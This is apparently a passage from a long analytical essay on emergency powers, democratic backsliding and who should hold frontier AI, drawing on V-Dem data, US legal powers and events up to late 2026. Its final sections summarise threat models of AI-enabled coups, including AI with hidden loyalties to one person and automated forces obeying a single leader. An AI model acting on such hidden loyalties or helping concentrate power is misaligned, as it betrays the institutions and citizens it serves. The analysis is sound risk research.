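A government would reach the 80 per cent stage after six to seven and a half months. Ackerman expected few emergencies to survive it unless attackers kept striking. Leaders would also have a reason to use their powers mildly, because they would soon need the opposition's votes. Legislators afraid of looking weak could vote for the emergency at first, when their votes would not change the result, then oppose it once the panic had passed.

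He offered some evidence that enough representatives would vote against an extension. In the 435-member House, 88 votes would block one at the last stage. The Congress that passed the USA PATRIOT Act by overwhelming margins in 2001 included 115 representatives who sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on at least 12 of 15 issues. Those records covered many different bills, though, and a vote to end an emergency is riskier for a politician.

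Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that the government could not hide its mistakes. This oversight would matter a great deal with AI, because legislators who cannot see how an agency is using a model have little basis for deciding how to vote.

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, criticised talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of danger. A more practical problem with Ackerman's plan is that it relies on an ordinary statute, which a frightened majority could repeal. He suggested a statute because he thought a constitutional amendment had no chance in the United States.

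The escalator also fits some AI dangers better than others. Ackerman designed it for occasional attacks and admitted that no legal structure would hold up under constant ones. A cyberattack by a swarm might pass in weeks, but copies of stolen weights could remain dangerous for years, and a minority in Congress could end the emergency while they were still in circulation. Congress would then have to deal with the danger through ordinary law, which may be the better outcome, since a danger that lasts for years needs permanent rules.

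### Do emergencies weaken democracies?

Bjørnskov and Voigt scored constitutions by how easily they let an executive declare an emergency and how much power the executive then gains. In a 2022 study, they compared these scores with what happened after natural disasters. For disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. Human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

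The researchers had not expected to find that stronger emergency powers were associated with more deaths. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. Countries with weak public services may also be the ones that adopt strong emergency powers, so the powers may not have caused the deaths. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that giving governments more freedom to act in an emergency saves lives.

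*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) tests this more directly, using data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 to see whether democracy declined more often under a state of emergency. In the version published in *Comparative Politics* in 2021, democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode during a state of emergency. An earlier draft, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59 per cent for the same number of countries and the same years. The size of the estimate therefore seems to depend on how they set up the analysis, but erosion was more likely under a state of emergency in both versions.

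The 75 per cent increase is relative. If 4 in 100 democracies eroded in an ordinary year, 7 in 100 would erode in a year under an emergency.

The finding is also a correlation. Governments declare emergencies during wars, uprisings and terrorist campaigns, which can damage a democracy even without a declaration. Leaders who already want to weaken the courts may also declare an emergency for that purpose. Either pattern would make emergencies look more harmful than they are. In the 2019 draft, Lührmann and Rooney compared an emergency to a fever, a symptom of illness that may also make the patient worse.

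Selection can also hide harm, because a leader who can get the same powers another way doesn't need to declare an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government under Narendra Modi used presidential orders in ways that amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A study that counts only formal emergencies would put such years in the comparison group and so make emergencies look less harmful.

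A stronger study would compare similar crises in similar countries with and without an emergency declaration. Until someone does that, the numbers are a good reason to watch a democracy closely during an emergency, but they are a poor estimate of how much damage the emergency does. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago's law review, tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mostly by speeding the growth of a repressive state and by corroding democratic politics. If so, ending an emergency on time would prevent only part of the damage.

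### Three emergencies that ended differently

In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt signed the order that led to the internment of Japanese Americans. The army removed about 120,000 people from the West Coast, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens, and most spent years in camps. The Census Bureau helped the army find them by supplying counts of Japanese Americans for individual city blocks.

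Fred Korematsu refused to leave his home and was convicted. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three in December 1944, largely accepting the army's claim of military necessity. In a separate case the same day, it ruled that the government could not keep detaining a citizen it admitted was loyal. The army had announced the end of the mass exclusion a day earlier, so the executive had already begun to undo the policy.

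Repairing the wrong took much longer. A federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction in 1983 because the government had withheld evidence that undercut the army's claims. Congress apologised in 1988 and paid each surviving internee $20,000. The Supreme Court disowned the ruling in 2018, in a decision that upheld President Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. The case is strong evidence against deferring to the executive, since the judges trusted its information and some of it was misleading.

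Much of the American response to the 2001 attacks had no clear end. Congress authorised military force with one dissenting vote and no expiry date. The PATRIOT Act set an expiry date for sixteen surveillance provisions, but Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. President Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks, and presidents of both parties renewed it every year for more than two decades.

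The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was supposed to prevent this. It originally let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote in both chambers. After a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made that method unconstitutional, Congress switched to a resolution that the president can veto. In practice, ending an emergency against a president's wishes now takes two-thirds of both chambers. At the last stage of Ackerman's escalator, 21 per cent of a legislature could end one.

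Trump used that veto in 2019, after Congress voted to end the emergency he had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the number needed. Lührmann and Rooney wrote in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy* that American democracy was much more robust than Turkey's but that the declaration carried real risks.

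South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers broke through a blockade of armed soldiers and police to reach the chamber (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members demands it. The 190 members present, out of 300, voted unanimously to demand it, and the cabinet lifted the decree about six hours after Yoon had announced it.

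The Assembly impeached Yoon within two weeks, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. The court credited the quick end of martial law partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

A trial court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, prosecutors want the death penalty, and a ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*. A separate seven-year sentence, partly for using his security service to resist arrest, became final in July. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) reports that his defence minister received 30 years.

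The courts have not upheld every conviction in full. On 19 November the Supreme Court called the martial law unconstitutional but overturned the 15-year sentence of the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo. The judges found it hard to establish that he meant to undermine the constitution when he proposed a cabinet meeting before the declaration. *South Korea's top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence* (News, 2026) reports that they upheld other findings against him, including that he had examined plans to cut off power and water to certain media outlets. His case has gone back to the appeals court.

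### What an American president could do to an AI company

Several American laws could reach frontier AI in a crisis, and some of them do not require a declared emergency.

| Power | What it allows | Main limits | Use on AI up to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (DPA), Title I | Priority for government orders, compulsory contracts, allocation of services | Unclear whether it covers products a firm does not make; expiry date | Threatened against Anthropic in February 2026 |
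| DPA, Title VII | Compulsory reports to the government | Information only | Reports on training and safety tests under President Biden |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Blocking or banning transactions with a foreign connection | Declared emergency over a mainly foreign threat; exemption for informational materials | Limits on American investment in Chinese AI |
| Export controls | Restricting foreigners' access to a technology | Must concern foreign access; little court review | Anthropic, June 2026 |
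| Communications Act, section 706 | Controlling or closing communications networks | War or a proclaimed threat of war | None known |
| Military Selective Service Act, section 18 | Seizing a plant that refuses a military order | Goods for the armed forces; fair payment | None known |

The DPA is the broadest of these. The government routinely uses it to have its orders filled first. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the power to make a company accept new contracts is much less settled. The Pentagon could argue that Claude without its contractual limits is the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the act's wording arguably favours the government here. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained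 model looks much more like a new product. It might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

Nobody has tested this in court, because the Trump administration turned to the supply chain designation instead. Joel Dodge, a lawyer quoted in Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), said that no government had used the act to force a company to provide a product it considered unsafe. But the threat of an order can be enough to make a company comply. In June, Trump said he would consider using the DPA on AI developers but was not sure he would have to, according to TASS's *Трамп допустил использование госконтроля над разработчиками ИИ*.

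The act's expiry date has been a weak limit. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals by Congress since 1950. Congress let the act lapse for about two months in late 2025, and the next expiry date was 30 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump nevertheless invoked the act on 22 October to support oil projects.

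IEEPA has met more resistance from judges. In 2020 federal courts blocked Trump's attempt to use it to ban TikTok, partly because the law exempts informational materials. No court has decided whether that exemption covers a model's weights. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, ruling six to three that IEEPA did not authorise them. Rozenshtein notes that courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous wording, and that scepticism would also help an AI company fighting a far-reaching DPA order.

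The government has used export controls more forcefully than any other power on the list. The voluntary reviews under the June 2026 executive order gave officials no authority to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for foreigners, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the department's order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

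The government was apparently worried about a way round the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic said officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow problem. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* reports that Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and found that other public models could discover the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, although two days earlier it had called for the government to have the power to block models that posed unacceptable risks.

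A rule about foreigners also took a product away from Americans, without a declared emergency or a vote in Congress. The law behind export controls exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies in court. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but on narrower grounds than Anthropic used against the Pentagon.

Outright seizure has less legal support. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because Congress had not given him that power, and he returned the mills. The DPA originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A president who wanted to seize a company's model weights today would have to rely on a broad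 reading of another statute or ask Congress for a new one.

### What made suspensions reversible

Who had the power to end the emergency mattered more than whether the country was a democracy. South Korea's Assembly could end it with an ordinary majority and without the president's agreement, which the US Congress usually cannot do. American courts reversed Truman's seizure of the steel mills in eight weeks and Trump's tariffs in about a year, in both cases because the president had claimed a power that Congress had not clearly granted. They failed Korematsu, whose case depended on facts that the army controlled.

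Expiry dates helped only when renewing a power was politically difficult. Congress made most of the expiring PATRIOT Act provisions permanent at the first opportunity. Ackerman's proposal to require a larger legislative majority for each renewal would address this weakness, but no country has tried it in a serious emergency.

The outcome in South Korea also depended on people at the scene. Lawmakers could reach the chamber, and the soldiers sent to stop them did not use all the force they had. The same constitution might have failed if the troops had been more determined.

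A government can usually return what it seizes in an emergency. Truman gave the steel mills back, and their owners could run them as before. If officials obtained a model's weights, a court could order them to return or delete the file, but it would struggle to verify that no copy remained. Emergency control of a model would therefore be much easier to end fully if the government had directed how the company used it without taking a copy.

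## How often democracies stop being democracies

A government that copies a model's weights in an emergency can keep them, and so can every later government. If the country later stops being a democracy, an autocracy inherits the model without having to build or steal it. The case for democratic holders therefore depends partly on how long democracies last.

### From backsliding to breakdown

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo described backsliding as a process in which the state weakens or removes the institutions that sustain a democracy. She argued that military coups and crude election fraud had become less common since the Cold War, while more elected leaders were weakening the checks on their power one at a time. She called this executive aggrandizement. For example, a leader might use a loyal majority in parliament to pack a court, then rely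 on the court to approve an election law that protects that majority. Each step can be legal, and opponents may struggle to say which one went too far.

A backsliding democracy breaks down when it becomes an autocracy. In V-Dem's scheme, this usually means dropping from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy. Hungary was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán came to power in 2010, and Nord and colleagues have classed it as an electoral autocracy since 2018.

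V-Dem identifies backsliding countries by looking for declines in the electoral score, one of the two parts of the Liberal Democracy Index. It first looks for a drop of more than 0.01 in a single year. If such drops add up to more than 0.1 over several years, V-Dem calls the decline an episode and dates it from when the decline began. It treats smaller movements as possible measurement error.

This threshold prevents false alarms but can cause long delays. Britain and Cambodia first appeared on V-Dem's list in the 2026 report, although V-Dem dates Britain's decline from 2020 and Cambodia's from 2015. Anyone who waited for the list before withdrawing an AI system from a backsliding government could be years late.

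### Fifteen out of twenty-eight

Forty-four countries, with 41 per cent of the world's population, were backsliding at the end of 2025. Sixteen were already autocracies when the decline began, and 28 were democracies. Fifteen of those 28 democracies (54 per cent) have since broken down, including Georgia and Mexico. Nord and colleagues conclude from this that a democracy that starts to backslide is more likely to break down than to survive.

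The 54 per cent is not a reliable base rate, because it covers only the countries that were on the list at one moment. It is a bit like estimating how deadly a disease is from the patients in hospital today, a group that includes some who arrived yesterday and excludes those who have already recovered or died.

V-Dem first identified eight of the 13 surviving democracies in its last two reports, and Nord and colleagues regard them as early in the process. Leaving them out raises the share that has broken down to 75 per cent. But the list also excludes countries that have turned round, ten of which Nord and colleagues count separately as "U-turns". Nine of the ten were democracies when they began to backslide. Of these nine, Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland turned round before breaking down. Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia broke down and then restored democracy, although Zambia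 has since slipped back. Benin broke down and has not recovered.

| Democracies counted | Total | Broke down | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still backsliding in 2025 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| The same, without the eight recent cases | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Still backsliding, plus the nine U-turns | 37 | 19 | 51% |

Even the last row is incomplete. South Korea is no longer on the list because its decline ended with its democracy intact, but it does not yet count as a U-turn. Turkey is also off the list, because it stabilized as an autocracy. Calculating a proper rate would require following every democracy from the start of its episode to the end.

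*How Democracies Prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) uses V-Dem's data since 1900 to distinguish a democracy's ability to avoid backsliding from its ability to avoid breakdown once backsliding has begun. Democracies had mostly been good at avoiding backsliding, though less so since the Cold War. Once it began, only about one in five escaped breakdown. From 1993 onwards, the researchers counted 59 episodes of backsliding and 36 breakdowns. Strong courts and a history of strong democratic institutions were associated with resilience. Wealth was associated with avoiding backsliding but not with surviving it.

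*When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), by Marina Nord and four co-authors, is more hopeful. It found that 52 per cent of all episodes of autocratization since 1900 had turned into U-turns, as had 73 per cent of those in the past 30 years. About nine in ten U-turns returned a country to its earlier level of democracy or raised it higher. The two studies are compatible, because a country such as Bolivia counts as a breakdown in the earlier study and a recovery in the later one. The later study also includes episodes that began in autocracies.

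A return to democracy is only partly reassuring for AI risk. Mauritius fell into V-Dem's autocratic categories in 2023 and was a democracy again by 2025. Two years is enough time for a government to copy a model's weights or build a surveillance system that later governments find useful.

Freedom House also finds a long decline. In every year from 2006 to 2024, scores in its survey fell in more countries than they rose. In 2024, they fell in 60 countries and rose in 34.

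### The United States falls from 20th to 51st

Of the 44 backsliding countries, the United States matters most for frontier AI. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index was 0.79 in 2023, 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. The 24 per cent fall in 2025 moved it from 20th to 51st place. After more than 50 years as a liberal democracy, it is no longer classed as one, though it remains close to the threshold.

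Nord and colleagues describe this as the largest one-year fall in American history, in data that go back to 1789. They find only six larger one-year falls anywhere since 2000, five after military coups and one after the Tunisian president seized extra powers. Orbán took about four years to produce a comparable decline in Hungary, and Narendra Modi took about ten in India.

Most of the damage was to limits on the president and to freedom of expression:

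| Component | Earlier score (2023 or 2024) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative limits on the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Judicial limits on the executive | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Civil liberties and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while a Congress controlled by his party passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. His administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved. He dismissed inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside the government, at 17 or more agencies. V-Dem's experts rated congressional oversight of the executive at 3.2 out of 4 in 2023 and 1.4 in 2025.

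The component for the courts fell less. People and organisations had filed more than 600 lawsuits against the administration, and judges blocked some of its main policies, including orders punishing law firms that had represented Trump's opponents. But Nord and colleagues also say the administration refused to follow some court orders. Boese and colleagues found that strong courts are associated with resilience, so the smaller fall is a modestly hopeful sign.

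Because 2025 was not an election year, the scores for the conduct of elections still reflected the 2024 vote, which V-Dem's experts considered free and fair. The overall electoral score was 0.74, well above the 0.5 that V-Dem requires for an electoral democracy. On these figures, the United States had lost many of its limits on the executive but was not close to democratic breakdown.

The decline began before 2025. The index fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term and only partly recovered under President Biden. Freedom House's score for the United States dropped from 94 out of 100 in 2010 to 83 in 2020. Even so, few people planning AI policy in 2023 would have expected such a sharp change in two years. A rule written in 2023 to reserve some AI system for liberal democracies would now exclude the United States, where companies build most of the leading models.

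### What the midterms showed

Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, said in a V-Dem Institute statement that the 2026 midterm elections would be a "critical test" of American democracy. There was reason for concern because the Justice Department had asked nearly every state for its voter lists and sued the 24 that refused. Trump had also tried to require proof of citizenship from new voters by executive order, though courts blocked many parts of it. In March, Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) warned that a bill in Congress with a similar requirement could keep eligible people from voting, citing an estimate that 52 per cent of registered voters had no valid passport in their current legal name.

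The government also chose not to invite observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which the United States belongs. CP24's *Europe security body says monitors not invited to U.S. elections* (2026) reports that this had never happened before. ODIHR (2026), the OSCE office that monitors elections, published a statement of regret. According to Heilprin's *White House defends excluding OSCE observers at U.S. midterms* (2026), the White House replied that Americans could oversee their own elections.

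The vote on 3 November was fairly normal. NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026) found no widespread disruption, and fears about immigration agents near polling places did not come true. The Justice Department sent monitors to every state. New Mexico officials complained that some monitors were questioning voters in one county, and the department promised to deal with it. As the results came in, Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept them.

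The president's party, the Republicans, lost both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. The Democrats took seven Republican Senate seats to reach at least 54, and the Associated Press estimated that they would have about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*).

Pew Research Center's *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of voters thought officials had run the US midterm elections well nationally. Among people who voted for Democratic House candidates, 97 per cent thought so, compared with 63 per cent of those who voted for Republicans. This gap is not surprising, since supporters of the losing side usually have less confidence. Only 44 per cent of Republican voters were confident that officials had counted postal ballots accurately.

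It is ordinary for a governing party to lose Congress. *US midterms* (2026) notes that the president's party has lost ground in all but two midterms since the Second World War. In 2026 it was uncertain whether the administration would interfere with the vote or reject the result. It did neither on a scale that changed the outcome, which is good evidence that American elections can still take power away from a president's party. Nord and colleagues cite the political scientist Steven Levitsky's view that the United States already had some form of authoritarian government. The election counts against that view but does not refute it, because competitive authoritarian governments sometimes lose elections too.

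The election result may also restore some of the limits Congress places on the president. From January, Democratic majorities will be able to demand documents, refuse funding and reject the president's nominees. St. George (2026), in *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, calls this a major challenge to Trump's agenda, and 70 per cent of voters in the exit polls wanted Congress to check the president more. But the Democrats are far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Any recovery in oversight would appear mainly in V-Dem's scores for 2027, since the old Congress sits until the end of 2026.

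### Are the experts too gloomy?

Some political scientists doubt that the world is becoming less democratic. Andrew Little and Anne Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), objected that most evidence of a decline comes from expert judgement. They looked instead at things researchers can count, such as how often incumbents lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments jail. These measures showed little evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade.

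Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because they kept reading that democracy was in danger. V-Dem's statistical model can correct for an expert who is harsher than the others, but this is much harder if all the experts become harsher together. Little and Meng also accepted that leaders may now weaken democracy in ways that only a knowledgeable observer would notice.

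Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that countable measures miss much of what modern leaders attack, and that choosing and coding such measures also requires judgement. They tested V-Dem's data for growing pessimism and found little sign of it. Their point about coverage is strong, because a leader whose allies own most of the television stations can win an honest count, and the result will look like any other victory in the countable measures.

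Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, including Knutsen, stand by the data but think the annual report overstates the global decline of democracy. They also call the start and end points of episodes arbitrary in many respects, which is another reason for caution about the 54 per cent figure.

This dispute affects the global picture more than the American one, because Trump's dismissal of inspectors general and the 49 laws Congress passed are matters of public record. Experts can still disagree about how much such events should lower a country's score, and a fall of 0.18 in a year may be too large. The midterms, the kind of evidence that Little and Meng prefer, support a less pessimistic view.

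The record of rich democracies gives a more specific reason for optimism about the countries most likely to hold frontier AI. In *Modernization* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country with income per person above Argentina's in 1975, though 32 democracies had spent a total of 736 years above that level. Of 69 poorer democracies, 39 collapsed. In *How Great Is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), Daniel Treisman likewise found that failure becomes much less likely as a democracy grows richer and older. He estimated the risk for a country like the United States as extremely low.

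If V-Dem is right about Hungary, the record of rich democracies is no longer perfect, since Hungary's income was well above the Argentine level when its democracy broke down. The findings of Boese and colleagues also suggest that wealth mainly stops backsliding from starting, so it may give little protection to a rich country where backsliding is already under way. Few rich, old democracies have been in that position, so past data cannot settle how much danger the United States is in.

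### The risk over twenty years

A small yearly risk of breakdown becomes a larger risk over many years. If a democracy has the same chance p of breaking down each year, its chance of breaking down within 20 years is 1 − (1 − p)^20. The chance that at least one of five such countries breaks down in that time is 1 − (1 − p)^100, because five countries over 20 years make 100 country-years.

| Yearly risk | One democracy, 20 years | At least one of five, 20 years |
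|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1.6% | 28% | 80% |

The first two rates are plausible for rich democracies. Przeworski and Limongi found no failures in 736 years, but a yearly risk of 0.4 per cent would still produce such a record about one time in twenty. A rate of 0.5 per cent is therefore slightly pessimistic for these countries, while 0.1 per cent is easily consistent with their record.

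The third is a rough average for all democracies. Boese and colleagues counted 36 breakdowns over the 27 years from 1993 to 2019. If the world had about 85 democracies in a typical year, the average yearly risk of breakdown was about 1.6 per cent (36 breakdowns in roughly 2,300 country-years).

A democracy that is already backsliding probably faces a higher risk than any of these. If half of them break down within ten years, the yearly risk is nearly 7 per cent. An estimate for the United States might therefore be 0.1 per cent a year if we class it as a rich, old democracy, or about 70 times that if we class it as a backsliding one. The midterms are a reason to move towards the lower figure, but it is unclear how far.

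The calculation for five countries also assumes that their fates are independent, which is doubtful. The number of countries backsliding rose from 12 in 2005 to 44 in 2025. A financial crisis or a war can weaken many governments at once, and leaders learn from one another's methods. When a country as powerful as the United States backslides, others may also lose an ally that used to pressure would-be autocrats.

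Shared causes make it less likely that at least one democracy will break down, but more likely that several will break down together. Suppose each of five countries has a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one breakdown in 20 years is 39 per cent. In the extreme case, where all five can only break down together, the chance is 9.5 per cent, but any breakdown includes all five. If each ally has a full copy of a model's weights, a single breakdown is enough to give an autocrat the weights. If the allies are supposed to restrain one another, several breakdowns at once are the greater danger.

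### Autocracies change hands too

Autocracies are not stable holders of frontier AI either. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They defined a regime as a particular ruling group and its rules for choosing leaders, so one country could have several in a row. If about 70 autocracies existed in a typical year, the average regime lasted about 16 years within that period. That implies around 5 per cent failed each year, about three times the average rate for democracies.

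The two rates measure different events, though. A democratic breakdown turns a democracy into an autocracy, whereas about half of the regime changes that Geddes and colleagues studied replaced one autocracy with another. After a change of that kind, the new rulers might control the same data centres with no more restraint than the old ones.

The new rulers often come from inside the government. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik found that coups removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The handover of a frontier AI system after a coup might be disorderly, with rival factions each trying to seize it or take a copy.

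Autocracies can also become more repressive or more democratic. The number of closed autocracies rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. Seven of the ten autocracies on V-Dem's latest list of democratizing countries have already become democracies, but this 70 per cent success rate has the same weakness as the 54 per cent breakdown rate, because the list leaves out most attempts that failed earlier.

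China's regime has lasted far longer than average. The Communist Party has ruled since 1949, and party-run regimes tend to last longer than military ones. But control within the party can change suddenly. In October 1976, a month after Mao Zedong died, his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, ordered the arrest of Mao's widow and three of her allies, who had hoped to lead the country. China already had nuclear weapons at the time. Within a few years Deng Xiaoping had reversed many of Mao's policies, although China remained a closed autocracy.

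A foreign government that relied on a promise from Beijing about frontier AI would therefore have to worry about the next leader even if the Communist Party stayed in power. China removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, so the date of its next succession is harder to predict than that of an American election. The United States changes leaders more often, but on a known schedule and under public rules. A breakdown of American democracy would remove that predictability, along with the limits on power that made the country a safer holder of frontier AI.

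## Does AI weaken the checks that make democracies safer?

Past rates of democratic breakdown come from a time when every government needed large numbers of people to carry out its orders. Rulers need soldiers to fight, officials to run ministries and workers to pay taxes, and any of these people can refuse. Soldiers who carried out their orders half-heartedly helped end South Korea's martial law in 2024. If AI did the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler would have fewer people to persuade. This could happen in democracies as well as autocracies, so AI might weaken the limits on power that make democracies safer holders of the technology.

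### Rulers and the people they need

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains why the number of people matters. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. This coalition might be about half the voters in a democracy, and perhaps a thousand generals, police chiefs and party officials in a one-party state.

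Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on keeping supporters happy. In a coalition of 1,000 people, each member could receive $1 million, so bribery works well. In a coalition of 50 million, each would get $20, and the ruler would gain more support by spending the money on roads and hospitals that everyone uses. According to the theory, elected leaders treat their citizens better mainly because they need the support of more of them.

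The size of the coalition also affects loyalty. A supporter who helps a challenger can't be sure of a place in the next coalition. If the selectorate has 100 million members and the coalition 50 million, the chance of a place is about one in two. With a coalition of 1,000, it is one in 100,000. Members of a small coalition therefore have a strong reason to stick with their ruler.

AI could further shrink the coalition a president needs to stay in power, without any change in election law. A general is worth paying because battalions follow him, and he would be worth much less if the battalions were machines that took orders directly from the president. In a democracy, voters would still have the constitutional right to choose the leader, but their votes can remove a president only if officials count them honestly and soldiers won't help the loser stay in office.

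People have often failed to refuse. American soldiers carried out the internment of Japanese Americans, and three telegraph companies handed over copies of telegrams for 30 years. Refusal seems to protect better against a sudden, plainly illegal seizure of power than against an abuse that looks official or becomes routine.

### The comparison with oil

Taxpayers check a government's power more slowly than soldiers do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments that live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens, who take less part in politics when they pay no tax. Such governments can also use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, so the government has had a financial interest in keeping them healthy and educated. If AI did most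 of the work, much of the government's revenue might come from a few companies and their data centres instead.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, makes the same comparison but wrongly claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and their governments spend heavily on their citizens, but those citizens have no way to remove their rulers. People in a country that lived off AI could likewise be comfortable but have little say in how it is run.

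Political scientists disagree about how much harm oil does to politics. Michael Ross concluded in a 2015 review that oil tends to make autocracies last longer. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had followed individual countries over long periods in a 2011 study and found no such effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. The comparison with oil therefore gives more reason to expect AI revenue to entrench autocrats than to bring down established democracies. But Norway still needed its teachers, soldiers and tax inspectors after it found oil. AI could replace both the workers and the revenue they bring in, which no democracy has experienced.

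### Coups with few accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think established democracies are more exposed than their history suggests. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by a research organisation that studies advanced AI, they consider systems better than the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. AI of that kind would be far more capable than anything available when they wrote. They describe three dangers:

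- An institution could replace its staff with AI that puts one leader's instructions first.
- Someone who controls the development of an AI system could give it a hidden loyalty, so that it appeared to serve an institution while working for that person.
- A few company executives or officials could have exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's.

The first two dangers arise only if governments or armies use such systems widely. The third can arise without that, and it makes hidden loyalties harder to find, because auditors with weaker AI might miss what the leading developer had done.

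More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but attempts in mature democracies have been rare. Forethought attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. An automated force would offer the same protection only if its designers had built it in. A plotter might not need most of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

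Elected leaders also have a legal claim to obedience. A president who commands the armed forces could reasonably argue that military AI should follow presidential orders, and in a crisis might deploy it before anyone had decided how it should respond to illegal orders. Developers will face pressure to make such systems obey the law. But a constitutional crisis is often a dispute about what the law is, so the AI would have to follow someone's interpretation of it.

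*AI-Enabled Coups* compares democracies with autocracies only briefly. Its argument applies under any political system, since dictators depend on other people too. AI may do more for a dictator's security than for an elected president's, because coups are a common way for dictators to fall and automated guards that cannot conspire would reduce that threat. Automation could also protect an elected government from its own generals, provided the generals did not control the machines.

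Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call the risk of an AI-enabled coup "alarmingly high" but do not give a probability. Nobody has carried out such a coup, so their case depends on reasoning and invented scenarios. The reasoning about soldiers is persuasive because it follows from how coups have worked. It is harder to judge whether one group could get far enough ahead of others to exploit exclusive access.

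Their argument also complicates the case for a democratic lead. They warn that whoever seized power in the country with the best AI might go on to dominate the rest of the world. The further ahead a democracy was, the more someone could gain by seizing power there.

### Losing influence without a plot

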